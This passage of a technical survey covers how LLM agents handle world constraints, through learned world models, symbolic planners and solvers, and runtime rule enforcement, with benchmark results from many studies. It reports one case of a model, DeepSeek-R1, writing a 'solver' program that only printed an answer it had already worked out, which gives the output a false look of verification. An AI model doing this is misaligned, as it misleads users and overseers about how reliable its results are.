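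A wrong prediction can put the agent off a good action, so WorldEvolver shows a prediction only when the world model is confident in it. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of a word, that it writes. If these probabilities are p₁, …, pₙ, the confidence is their geometric mean,

q = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

A prediction of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a confidence of about 0.62, so with a threshold of 0.7 the agent would not receive it.

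With the open-weight model Gemma-4-26B, the share of ALFWorld predictions that exactly matched the real result rose from 3.6% to 52.9%. Most of the gain came from the records of past actions, which raised the share to 47.2% by themselves, compared with 7.5% for the rules alone.

Planning improved much less. Over five attempts per task with ReAct, Gemma's success rate rose from 23.9% to 26.1% in ALFWorld and from 44.4% to 52.2% in ScienceWorld. With GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate rose in two settings and fell in two others, and all four differences were within the margin of error.

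The filter appears useful, since agents did better with it in all eight comparisons. With GPT-5.4-mini and ReAct, ALFWorld success was 49.3% without a world model, 43.3% with WorldEvolver but no filter, and 50.7% with WorldEvolver and the filter. But the method depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy, and it needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

### Training the model to predict

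Instead of storing rules as text, developers can train the agent to predict better. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes one such method, RWML. The agent first explores an environment while software records each action and its result. During training, the agent sees a recorded history and an action, reasons about them, and predicts the result ŝ. A separate model E converts this prediction and the real result s into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The agent earns a reward of 1 if

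1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < τ,

where τ is a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to tell it whether it completed the task.

This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's success in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. It raised Qwen3-8B's success from 31.9% to 38.8% on τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service test Tau-bench. Rewarding only the correct output format raised ALFWorld success only to 15.1%, so most of the gain there came from learning to predict.

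Invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench, including invented tool names and incorrect arguments, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%, which is the most relevant result for world constraints. The training never rewarded the agent for valid calls, so this improvement came from learning what calls do.

RWML also works as preparation for ordinary training on task success. The combination reached 87.9% in ALFWorld, compared with 81.0% for success training alone. However, the results depend heavily on how the model learns to predict. Training Qwen2.5-7B to reproduce the exact wording of each result reduced its ALFWorld success to 2.8% and made it forget more of its general knowledge than RWML did. Weaker models also had trouble applying what they learned, as Qwen2.5-7B did on τ²-Bench.

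The Qwen Team worked at a larger scale in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), training world models on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven settings, including terminals, websites and phone apps. These models simulate an environment where an agent can practice and its mistakes do no harm.

An agent apparently learns more in simulated practice from failures that someone has designed than from those the simulator happens to produce. On Tool Decathlon, a test of tasks across 32 software applications, a Qwen agent scored 32.4% before practice and 31.5% after basic simulated practice. The score rose to 36.1% when the researchers gave the simulator a fuller description of the hidden environment and told it to create difficulties, such as intermittent errors and incomplete results. On MCPMark, another test of tool use, basic practice raised the score from 21.5% to 24.6%, and practice with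 the fuller description and added difficulties raised it to 33.8%.

A written rule is easier to correct than one learned through training. If a store changes its return policy, someone can delete the old rule from WorldMind's memory, but a model trained on that rule may need more training.

### Do agents make good use of predictions?

Even perfect predictions may not help an agent. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues gave nine models a simulator that exactly copied the environment. The agents could try an action in the simulator before taking it for real, in tasks that included Sokoban and moving objects with a robot arm.

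Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose slightly for GPT-5 (from 47% to 48%) and GPT-5-mini (from 41% to 43%). GPT-5 used the simulator in only about a fifth of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its success fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring agents to simulate every action made the results even worse. Many agents kept revising their plans without making progress or repeated the same actions.

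Part of this loss may come from the experiment's design. In the published algorithm, each simulated action uses one of the agent's limited turns, so an agent that simulates often has fewer real actions left. The models also had not been trained in when to use a simulator, and Qian and colleagues recommend such training. They also suggest that agents simulate and compare several options, since agents often used the simulator to confirm a single guess.

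Predictions also differ in how much they matter. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, September 2026) studied a small grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six of them, such as the positions of the agent and the key, affect the right decision. The other six include the position of a wandering object.

The usual measure of a world model's accuracy averages its errors over all twelve numbers. Wang and colleagues propose *decision-relevant prediction error*, which for a single predicted step is

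Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝⱼ − sⱼ)².

Here ŝⱼ is the predicted value of number j, sⱼ is its true value, and the weight wⱼ is zero if that number doesn't affect the decision. They average this over many steps.

In one comparison, two world models had total errors that differed by only 1%. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the model whose errors all concerned irrelevant facts, but only 37% of the time with the model whose errors mostly concerned relevant facts. Across 55 world models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error, where −1 would mean that success always fell as error rose.

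This probably helps explain WorldEvolver's results. An exact match requires every word of an observation to be right, but most of those words may not affect the agent's next choice.

The evidence for the new measure comes mainly from 48 world models whose errors the researchers designed. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven models that learned from data. One of these had learned from random play, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. It predicted most things well but failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up. Every plan that went through the door therefore appeared to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. A mistake like this barely affects an average over all predictions because the event is so rare.

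Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the grid world, a color showed which of two goals was a trap. An agent using a world model that was wrong only about the color succeeded 97% of the time in the original task, but 82% in the new one. A user constraint can also make an error matter. A world model that can't predict how hot a tool gets may be adequate for planning how to remove wrinkles from a suit, but not if the user wants to avoid heat.

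### False rules

An agent that draws a rule from one failure may choose the wrong explanation. If it fails to put a cup in a cabinet because the door is closed, it might conclude that cups can't go in cabinets. It would then stop trying and never see the evidence that the rule is false.

WorldMind can store a rule after a single contradiction. It discards near-duplicates but has no step for removing a rule that turns out to be wrong. To test how much damage wrong rules could do, Ren and colleagues replaced 20% of the stored entries with false rules. On the basic EB-ALFRED tasks, WorldMind's score for completed subgoals fell from 63.0% to 46.7%, below the 55.3% that ReAct scored with no stored rules.

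The judge is also important. In a separate test with GPT-3.5-turbo, the full system's average subgoal score was 58.9%. The score fell to 45.0% with all memory and checking switched off, and to 33.9% with memory but no judge. Ren and colleagues examined ten failed runs and found that some failed because a rule was too general, so they suggest storing narrower ones. A rule that a cup won't go into a cabinet while the door is closed, for example, would do much less harm than a broader one.

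XENON waits for more evidence before ruling out an action. If a valid action fails 30% of the time by chance, a single failure will wrongly rule it out 30% of the time, but two in a row will do so only 9% of the time. XENON can also return to an action after revising the ingredients.

WorldEvolver gives each new rule a score of 1. When a later observation supports or contradicts the rule, the score rises or falls by 1/N, where N is the number of rules in memory. The software leaves out any rule whose score has dropped to zero. This can be very slow, because with 50 rules in memory it would take about 50 contradictions to remove a false one.

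### Actions that cannot be undone

With these methods, an agent learns rules by breaking them, which is acceptable in a game that researchers can restart. A failed attempt to open a cabinet wastes a few seconds. But an agent should not find out that a ticket is nonrefundable by buying the wrong one, or learn what a delete command does by losing the user's files. Waiting for repeated failures before accepting a rule guards against false rules, but it also means the agent must repeat harmful mistakes.

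The agent may also learn nothing about user constraints from this loop. If it steams the suit and the suit comes out smooth, as it predicted, it has no contradiction to turn into a rule.

Simulation is one way to avoid a serious mistake. In an example from Qian and colleagues, an agent trapped in a room uses a simulator to find out whether it can break down the door or crawl through a vent before trying either. *Qwen-AgentWorld* likewise gives irreversible operations as a reason to train agents in simulated environments. But a learned simulator may be least reliable for irreversible actions, because few recordings of them are likely to exist. The world model described earlier failed for this reason, as its training data rarely showed the key being picked up.

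When WorldEvolver has low confidence in a prediction, it hides the prediction and lets the agent act anyway. WorldMind skips the prediction if the agent doesn't know where the object is, and the agent still acts. Acting despite uncertainty makes sense when a mistake wastes only one turn, but if the action is irreversible, uncertainty is a reason to stop.

Ren and colleagues warn against using WorldMind as a standalone safety layer, and recommend adding explicit safety constraints and outside verification before real-world use. For example, an agent that books travel could be required to get the user's approval before paying for anything nonrefundable. The agent would have this rule from the start, and could learn other rules by trial and error when breaking them would do less harm.

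## What does a symbolic planner guarantee, and where does that guarantee end?

An agent that learns rules from its own failures has to break each rule at least once. An older approach is to write the rules down first and leave the planning to a search program. A *symbolic planner* takes a formal description of the actions, the starting state and the goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A *solver* searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic conditions, such as a spending limit. Neither program can process a request in ordinary language, so a language model translates the request into a formal problem, and the planner or solver finds the plan.

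### A translator and a planner

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combines GPT-4 with a planner in this way. It uses PDDL, which splits a planning problem into two files. The domain file defines the actions, with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. An expert writes the domain file once, and GPT-4 writes a problem file for each request after seeing one worked example. The planner, Fast Downward, then finds a plan, which GPT-4 translates into ordinary language.

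For the wrinkled suit, the domain file might contain this action:

```
(:action smooth
  :parameters (?t - tool ?g - garment)
  :precondition (and (holding ?t) (wrinkled ?g)
                     (not (high-heat ?t)))
  :effect (not (wrinkled ?g)))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders, which the planner fills with objects from the problem file. Suppose that file lists a steamer, a spray bottle, and the fact `(high-heat steamer)`. A plan to pick up the steamer and smooth the suit with it fails at the second step, because the precondition `(not (high-heat steamer))` is false. The planner discards that plan and uses the spray bottle. It can't propose an iron, because the file doesn't list one.

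Liu and colleagues tested the system on seven kinds of problem, with 20 tasks of each. The planner had 200 seconds per task. Where the search for the shortest plan ran out of time, they also tried a setting that accepts longer plans:

| | GPT-4 alone, any correct plan | LLM+P, shortest plan | LLM+P, longer plans allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grippers (moving objects between rooms) | 50% | 95% | 100% |
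| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% | – |
| Storage (stacking crates) | 25% | 85% | – |
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Termes (building towers) | 0% | 20% | – |
| Tyreworld (changing tires) | 15% | 10% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0% | 0% | – |

Most of the failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, for instance, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the planner couldn't find a route across the floor. Without the worked example, the system solved none of the 140 tasks.

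### What the guarantee covers

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns satisfies the formal description, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Most classical planners are both, given enough time. But the guarantee applies to the formal description, which may differ from what the user wants.

Let F be the set of plans that the formal description allows, and U the set of plans that satisfy the user's actual constraints. A sound planner returns a plan from F. That plan is certain to satisfy the user only if

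F ⊆ U,

which means that every plan the description allows also meets the user's constraints. If the translation drops a constraint, F may include plans that the user would reject. If it makes a constraint too strict, F may be empty even though U is not, and the planner will then report that a feasible task is impossible.

If the language model omits `(high-heat steamer)`, the planner will assume the steamer is not a high-heat tool, because classical planners treat any starting fact missing from the file as false. It can then return a plan that steams the suit, which the user would reject. A *validator*, a program that simulates a plan against the PDDL files, will still find the plan valid because it reads the same faulty file.

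### Planning a trip with a solver

Global constraints suit a solver well, because it applies all the conditions together. For the earlier example of a $500 trip, the budget is one line:

flight + hotel + museum + meals ≤ 500.

The museum costs $40 and the meals cost $80, so the flight and hotel can cost at most $380 together. Another condition excludes hotel A, which requires three nights, and leaves hotel B at $210. The flight can then cost at most $170, which rules out the morning flight at $200 and leaves the evening flight at $150. Because of the museum's opening hours, the visit moves to the next day. The solver never returns the $530 plan that step-by-step repair produced along the way.

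Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, applied this approach to TravelPlanner. The language model first lists the steps needed to encode a request, such as adding up the costs and requiring the total to stay within budget. It then turns each step into code for Z3, a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, which handles logic and arithmetic together. These are the results on the 1,000 test requests:

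| | Plan delivered | Plan met every constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus with the solver | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4 with the solver | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Mistral Large with the solver | 69.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 planning directly | 100% | 4.4% |

When the solver-based system failed, it usually delivered no plan. Even with Mistral Large, the weakest of the three translators, 97% of the delivered plans were correct.

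People wrote much of the encoding in advance. The prompt contains three example requests, each with a complete list of steps in nine sections, from destination cities to budget, and handwritten code for almost every kind of step. These examples cover most of TravelPlanner's constraints, so the model mainly has to adapt their code to a new request. The exact wording mattered less, since the pass rate with GPT-4 on a smaller set of requests fell only from 93.3% to 86.7% when GPT-4o rewrote the prompts.

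Hao and colleagues also tried four new kinds of problem, giving GPT-4o a short description of each and one travel example. It found the best answer in 72% to 100% of cases, depending on the problem. Its failures included both kinds of translation error. One task was to choose the highest-scoring set of different blocks. Two of the 25 programs didn't require the blocks to be different, so the solver chose the same blocks repeatedly. In a warehouse task, four programs required one variable to have two values at once, which made a feasible problem impossible to solve.

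A faithful translation can still omit something the user never thought to mention. In a sample from the study, three people want to travel from Atlanta to Minnesota and back without driving themselves. The plan starts with a taxi ride of more than 16 hours, then a sculpture garden and dinner on the same day, and ends with a 17-hour taxi ride home. Few travelers would accept this plan, but the taxi rides violate none of the encoded conditions, and their total cost of $3,740 fits the group's $7,900 budget.

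### When no plan exists

A complete solver can also prove that a set of conditions has no solution, whereas a language model's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists.

In Hao and colleagues' system, each condition has a label in ordinary words. If the conditions conflict, the solver, Z3, returns the labels of a set of conditions that cannot all hold, called an *unsatisfiable core*. The language model uses these labels to explain the problem and suggest a change. In one case, the label showed that the first flight was invalid. The model found that there were no flights between St. Petersburg and Rockford, searched for other destinations and proposed one. The user can accept a suggestion, refuse it or propose something else. The model then edits the code, and the solver tries again.

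The researchers tested this on 39 impossible requests for Christmas trips and 12 TravelPlanner requests that they had made impossible. Some of the simulated users accepted every suggestion, while others refused to change one thing, such as the destination. Within ten rounds, the system found a feasible plan in 78.6% of the Christmas cases and 85.0% of the TravelPlanner cases. Without the solver, success fell to about 25% on both sets. With the solver but without its reasons, the success rates were 63.7% and 80.0%.

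Simulated users who would not change their budget were the hardest to satisfy on the Christmas trips, with a success rate of 59.0%. Keeping the budget fixed means giving up something else, and often several things. The tests also count any feasible plan that respects the user's one fixed demand as a success, but a real user might dislike the compromise for other reasons.

### Letting agents write the files

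LLM+P needs an expert to write the domain file. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has language models write both the domain file and the problem file. A central model, the *orchestrator*, turns the request into a structured summary and then into PDDL. A planner tries to solve the problem, and a validator reports errors. The orchestrator then chooses an agent to revise the files. One agent repairs syntax, another checks the timing of events, and another compares the constraints in the request with those in the PDDL. If none of these fits, the orchestrator can write instructions for a new agent. In the experiments, the system could run for up to four rounds.

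The May 2026 version of the study reports these success rates. The first four rows come from PlanBench, a set of formal planning problems, and the last three from Natural Plan:

| | GPT-5.4: alone → with agents | Gemini 3 Flash: alone → with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% → 90.0% | 99.2% → 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% → 100% | 96.8% → 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% → 100% | 97.0% → 97.3% |
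| Logistics with disguised names | 7.3% → 100% | 97.5% → 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% → 85.3% | 93.0% → 93.0% |
| Meeting friends | 85.3% → 81.3% | 84.4% → 84.0% |
| Multi-city trips | 5.3% → 3.3% | 98.4% → 98.0% |

The planner greatly helped GPT-5.4 with long sequences of actions, but Gemini 3 Flash could solve nearly all of those problems without it. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that such systems still struggle with *constraint satisfaction*, which means choosing values that meet several conditions at once, such as a meeting time that suits everyone. Smaller models did improve on some of these tasks. For example, GPT-5-mini's score on meeting friends rose from 24% to 53.3%.

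The low scores on trips probably reflect a difference in interpretation. Natural Plan counts a travel day as a day in both cities, whereas La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city of departure. A planner will faithfully apply either reading, but it can't determine which one the user meant. The scoring is also imprecise, because GPT-5-mini judged the plans against reference answers. When it judged the same plans three times, the success rate varied by up to 12 percentage points, so the small differences in the last three rows mean little.

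On long Sokoban puzzles, the agents raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13% to 34% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%.

*Training the Orchestrator* (June 2026) replaced the orchestrator with a small trained model. GPT-5-mini first ran the system on practice problems. The researchers kept the runs that ended in a plan the validator accepted and trained Llama-3-8B to choose the same agents as in those runs. Simple rules handled the obvious choices, such as calling the syntax agent after a syntax error. The cost of choosing agents fell from about $0.18 per task to $0.004, although most of the agents still used language models.

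The reported success rate was 94.9% on PlanBench and 88.8% on Natural Plan, compared with 91.6% and 51.5% when GPT-5-mini chose the agents. The large gain on Natural Plan may partly come from an easier test. The study counts a task as solved if the plan satisfies the PDDL files that the system wrote, so a plan could pass even if the system left out a constraint. The GPT-5-mini figures are identical to La Malfa and colleagues' averages, which came from comparing plans with reference answers. If the researchers reused those averages, the two sets of success rates were measured in different ways.

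### One added sentence

Huang and colleagues, whose definition of a constraint appeared in the first section, tested how well models translate constraints when no expert has prepared the encoding. They wrote 100 one-sentence constraints for each of two settings, Blocksworld and the coin-search game, and paired each constraint with a problem. The constraints fall into four categories:

- An *initial* constraint changes the starting state, for example by placing all the blocks on the table.
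- A *goal* constraint changes what the plan must achieve.
- An *action* constraint limits the sequence of actions, like the earlier rule about the red and yellow blocks.
- A *state* constraint limits the situations a plan may pass through, like the earlier limit on stack height.

Two further datasets made Blocksworld harder, one with 50 blocks in every problem and one with meaningless names. The models either planned directly or translated the problem into a formal language. The table shows the share of correct plans before and after adding the constraint. For PDDL, the model first wrote the files without the constraint and then edited them to include it:

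| | Gemini 3 Flash: direct | Gemini 3 Flash: PDDL | DeepSeek-R1: direct | DeepSeek-R1: PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 98% → 59% | 97% → 74% | 91% → 54% | 75% → 42% |
| Coin search | 93% → 57% | 88% → 57% | 89% → 49% | 62% → 39% |
| Blocksworld, 50 blocks | 97% → 42% | 71% → 43% | 44% → 31% | 41% → 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 88% → 25% | 100% → 55% | 24% → 15% | 82% → 23% |

Adding a one-sentence constraint often cut performance by about half, although the loss ranged from a quarter to almost three quarters in these results. Without the constraint, meaningless names did little harm to translation into PDDL, probably because the model only had to copy the rules. The constraint removed most of PDDL's advantage for DeepSeek-R1, but Gemini 3 Flash still did much better with PDDL than without it.

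The choice of formal language also mattered. On Blocksworld problems with constraints, Gemini 3 Flash produced correct plans 74% of the time using PDDL, 61% using PDDL3 and 22% using code for an SMT solver. PDDL3 has special syntax for constraints, but models made more syntax errors in it, perhaps because they had seen few examples in training. When Gemini could revise its files up to three times after an error message, its score rose to 74% with PDDL3 and 76% with PDDL. The fourth language, linear temporal logic, expresses rules about time, such as never entering a room. Huang and colleagues tested it only on a subset of the coin-search problems, where Gemini's score fell from 97% to 36%.

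SMT did poorly in this study but succeeded on TravelPlanner, where Hao and colleagues supplied handwritten code for most of the constraints. Here, the models had to work out how to represent each action and its effects over time.

### Is translation better than planning directly?

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on logic puzzles and the three Natural Plan tasks. The models either answered directly or wrote a program to find the answer. The prompts showed the required format but no example of a problem encoded as a program. Writing a program gave worse results than answering directly in 15 or 16 of the 24 combinations of model and task (the paper gives both figures).

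The programs also failed more often on problems with more constraints, even though the model only has to translate each condition and the solver does the searching. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the success rate on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half the rate on the fifth with the fewest.

Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 programs by hand and found that most of the errors in meaning were incorrectly encoded constraints. One program gave a meeting time as 9:16 instead of 9:18. The models could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no plan, and this fixed many of those failures. But a program with the wrong time runs normally and returns a plan, so nothing prompts a revision.

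DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked out an itinerary in its reasoning and then wrote a program that only printed it, with no constraints or search. Such a program provides no guarantee, so its output is no more reliable than a direct answer, even though it looks like a solver's.

These results support using translation when someone has already encoded the rules and the same kinds of constraint keep coming up, as at a travel agency. Translation also helps some models with long sequences of actions. For a one-off scheduling problem, a strong reasoning model may do better by planning directly, particularly if a separate program can check the result. Another advantage of a translation is that a person can inspect it, although few users can read PDDL.

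### Weighing preferences

Translation can also turn a soft preference into a hard constraint. In one of Hao and colleagues' handwritten examples, the user says that accommodations "should ideally be entire rooms", and the code requires an entire home or apartment for every stay. That suits TravelPlanner, which treats room type as compulsory, but a real traveler might prefer a private room to no trip. The unsatisfiable core could reveal the conflict only if the solver finds no plan. If the solver finds an expensive plan that meets the condition, the traveler may never learn that a cheaper room was available. *Training the Orchestrator* also includes agent instructions to encode phrases such as "would rather not" as hard constraints.

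The penalties in PDDL3 can keep the distinction. For the suit, a preference against heat could look like this:

```
(preference no-heat (always (not (heat-on))))

(:metric minimize (+ (total-cost)
                     (* 3 (is-violated no-heat))))
```

Suppose each action costs 1, using heat adds a penalty of 3, steaming takes two actions, and misting and smoothing takes four. Steaming then costs 2 + 3 = 5 and misting costs 4, so the planner chooses misting. With a penalty of 1, steaming would cost 3 and the planner would choose it. The planner finds the lowest total either way, but someone has to decide how many extra steps avoiding heat is worth. Users rarely give such numbers, and if a language model guesses them, the plan is optimal only for those guesses. Huang and colleagues' tests of PDDL3 don't show how well models make these guesses, because the tests included only hard constraints.

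### The cost of search

A complete planner may need a very long time. A problem with n variables and d possible values for each has up to dⁿ combinations, so 20 variables with ten values each give up to 10²⁰. Planners and solvers avoid checking most of these, but hard problems can still exceed any practical time limit.

Finding the best plan is often much harder than finding one that works. In LLM+P's cocktail tasks, Fast Downward found the shortest plan within 200 seconds only 20% of the time, but it solved every task when longer plans were acceptable. Soft preferences create the same difficulty because the planner must show that no other plan has a lower total penalty.

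Search usually took little time on TravelPlanner. On the 179 validation requests that produced a plan, Z3 averaged 38 seconds, while the language model took more than three minutes to write the steps and code. The whole process cost about $0.74 per request with GPT-4. Across the validation and test sets, 1.3% of requests reached the 30-minute limit.

When a planner runs out of time, it has neither found a plan nor proved that none exists. *Training the Orchestrator* discards such cases from its training data because a timeout doesn't show whether a problem is hard or impossible. An agent also shouldn't report a timeout as proof that a trip is impossible, because the user may then give up when a longer search would have found a plan.

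## Can rules be enforced at the moment the agent acts?

*Runtime enforcement* leaves the planning to the language model but checks each action against formal rules just before the agent takes it. Software can prevent the model from writing an impossible action, or it can let the model propose any action and reject those that break a rule. Both methods reliably stop the violations that the rules describe, but it is less certain that the agent will then finish its task.

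### Writing only possible actions

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that first explores through a camera and records the facts it needs, such as which cupboard holds the mug. A language model then writes a plan, and a PDDL description of the actions limits what the model can write.

The model writes each action one token at a time. Before each token, the software works out which actions have true preconditions and blocks every token that could not continue one of them. If C is the set of allowed tokens and p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, the new probability is

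p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w), summing over all w in C,

for tokens in C, and zero for all others. Suppose a robot is standing at a closed fridge with nothing in reach, and the model gives "take" a probability of 0.6, "open" 0.3 and "go" 0.1. "Take" drops to zero, "open" rises to 0.75 and "go" to 0.25. Once the model has written an action that opens the fridge, the software updates the state, and taking the milk becomes possible.

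Every plan written this way can be carried out in the house, provided that the PDDL description is correct and the agent has identified the right objects. But the plan may never reach the goal, since a robot can open and close a fridge forever without violating a precondition. Albinhassan and colleagues therefore add *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries many continuations, estimates how far each would leave the agent from the goal, and explores the promising ones further.

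They tested the two parts separately with three sizes of Qwen3.5 (4B, 9B and 27B), on ALFWorld and on VirtualHome, another household simulator. Within each model size, every version started from the same recorded facts. The table shows the share of tasks that the smallest and largest models completed:

| | VirtualHome: 4B | VirtualHome: 27B | ALFWorld: 4B | ALFWorld: 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.0% | 61.0% | 2.4% | 15.4% |
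| Long reasoning instead | 47.0% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 16.9% |
| Constraints only | 84.0% | 98.5% | 24.0% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 78.0% | 99.0% | 4.8% | 29.2% |
| Constraints and search | 94.5% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |

In ALFWorld, where plans are longer, constraints alone produced plans that were possible but usually missed the goal. Search alone spent some of its 250 seconds per task on impossible actions. When the two were combined, most of the remaining failures came from the camera stage, such as when the agent overlooked a fork that blended into the tabletop.

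The baselines don't include an ordinary symbolic planner working from the same facts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the language model adds to the search. Like WorldEvolver, the method needs access to the model's token probabilities.

### Rules about the order of actions

Preconditions concern the current state, but many workplace rules concern what the agent has already done. For instance, a shop's agent may have to identify a customer before it issues a refund. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a system for writing and enforcing such rules. A refund rule, adapted from their rule for looking up an order, could look like this:

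```
before(
  return_delivered_order_items(order_id = o), True,
  f: find_user_id_by_email(email = any),
  output(f) != "Error: user not found"
    && state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f))
```

Before any refund on order `o`, the agent must have successfully looked up a user by email, and that user must own the order. `True` means the rule applies to every refund. `output` refers to the lookup's result, and `state` reads the shop's database, because the call history may not include the order's owner. Other rules can require a later action, such as closing a file after opening it, or ban certain arguments.

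Agent-C translates each rule into logic. The refund rule becomes

∀t: (call t is a refund) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: (call t′ found the owner of the order).

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. If the model proposes a refund before looking anyone up, Agent-C rejects the call before it runs, because no later call can correct the order. It allows a call that opens a file, since the agent can still close the file later.

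After a rejection, Agent-C tries to get a different call from the model. With an open-weight model, it deletes the tokens of the rejected call and generates new ones from that point. With a commercial model, it has to send the whole prompt again. If several attempts fail, it records an error message for the model to read on its next turn. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks when rejected calls were deleted and regenerated, and 36.5% when the whole prompt was sent again.

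Kamath and colleagues prove that if the history so far follows the rules, it still follows them after any call that Agent-C allows. They also prove that every session that ends normally follows all the rules, but this proof doesn't cover sessions that end in an error. For example, if the agent tries to stop while a file is still open, Agent-C detects the missing step and ends the session with an error, leaving the file open.

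The tests used the retail and airline tasks of Tau-bench. The table shows results without Agent-C and then with it. A task counts as successful only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule:

| | Retail: rules followed | Retail: successful | Airline: rules followed | Airline: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% → 100% | 11.3% → 42.1% | 34.7% → 100% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
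| GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

The perfect scores are expected from the proofs, and they don't measure whether every policy was encoded. The success rates are more informative. Agent-C raised them a great deal for the small models, but by only 1.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks, even though it prevented all violations and the model had broken a rule in 30% of those tasks without it. Most of the runs that would otherwise have broken a rule evidently still failed for some other reason. The checks also increased the average time per task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

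### What happens after a block

Blocking an action that would ruin the task can make an agent more successful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied airline tasks in τ²-Bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error. Four short programs that checked the database before each change raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

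The checks did not help with the retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden requests. They also couldn't make the agent find another approach. In one airline task, the agent repeatedly got the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

Weaker models are particularly bad at trying something different after an action fails. Albinhassan and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5 in ALFWorld with no constraints, choosing one action at a time from the camera image. After its first failed action, the 4B model immediately repeated it 72% of the time, compared with 18% for the 27B model. Even the larger model completed only about a quarter of the tasks in which an action had failed.

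*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems on Tau-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended successfully without a violation. Runs with at least one block succeeded at most 21% of the time, and close to 0% of the time in the harder retail tasks. The agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. However, the verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, and after three rejections in a turn the software accepted the last proposal. These results are evidence that small models recover badly from criticism, but not that formal rules are ineffective.

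Most enforcement systems leave recovery to the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. The enforcement systems typically blocked the action, logged the violation or aborted the task. Only Agent-C generated a compliant alternative, and it replaces one action at a time rather than a longer part of the plan. The review assigns very low certainty to the evidence for Agent-C's perfect compliance and for the low success rates in Sah and colleagues' study, because each finding comes from one or two studies in narrow settings.

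### Allowed steps that lead to a dead end

An agent can get stuck even if every action it takes is allowed. Suppose the trip in the earlier example has a $500 budget, and a rule blocks any booking that would exceed it. The agent books the morning flight for $200, hotel B for $210 and meals for $80, all of which the rule allows. It has now spent $490, so the rule blocks the $40 museum visit. The $150 evening flight would have left enough money for the museum, but the agent can't switch to it if the morning ticket is nonrefundable.

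Agent-C would not prevent this. It checks that some continuation could satisfy the rules, but the rules can't refer to the results of future calls, so the check doesn't account for what the remaining bookings will cost. ProbGuard, one of the systems in Dantas and colleagues' review, uses records of earlier runs to estimate how likely a later violation is. This warns the agent but doesn't give it an alternative plan.

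*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines enforcement with a plan that software checks in advance. The model writes the plan as a flowchart, with branches for what the tools might return. A verifier then checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that no branch gets stuck, and that every path follows the policies. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a reservation without first checking whether the customer has already flown. The model has eight retries to correct the plan. It can also use ready-made procedures, such as one for refunds, that have passed the same checks.

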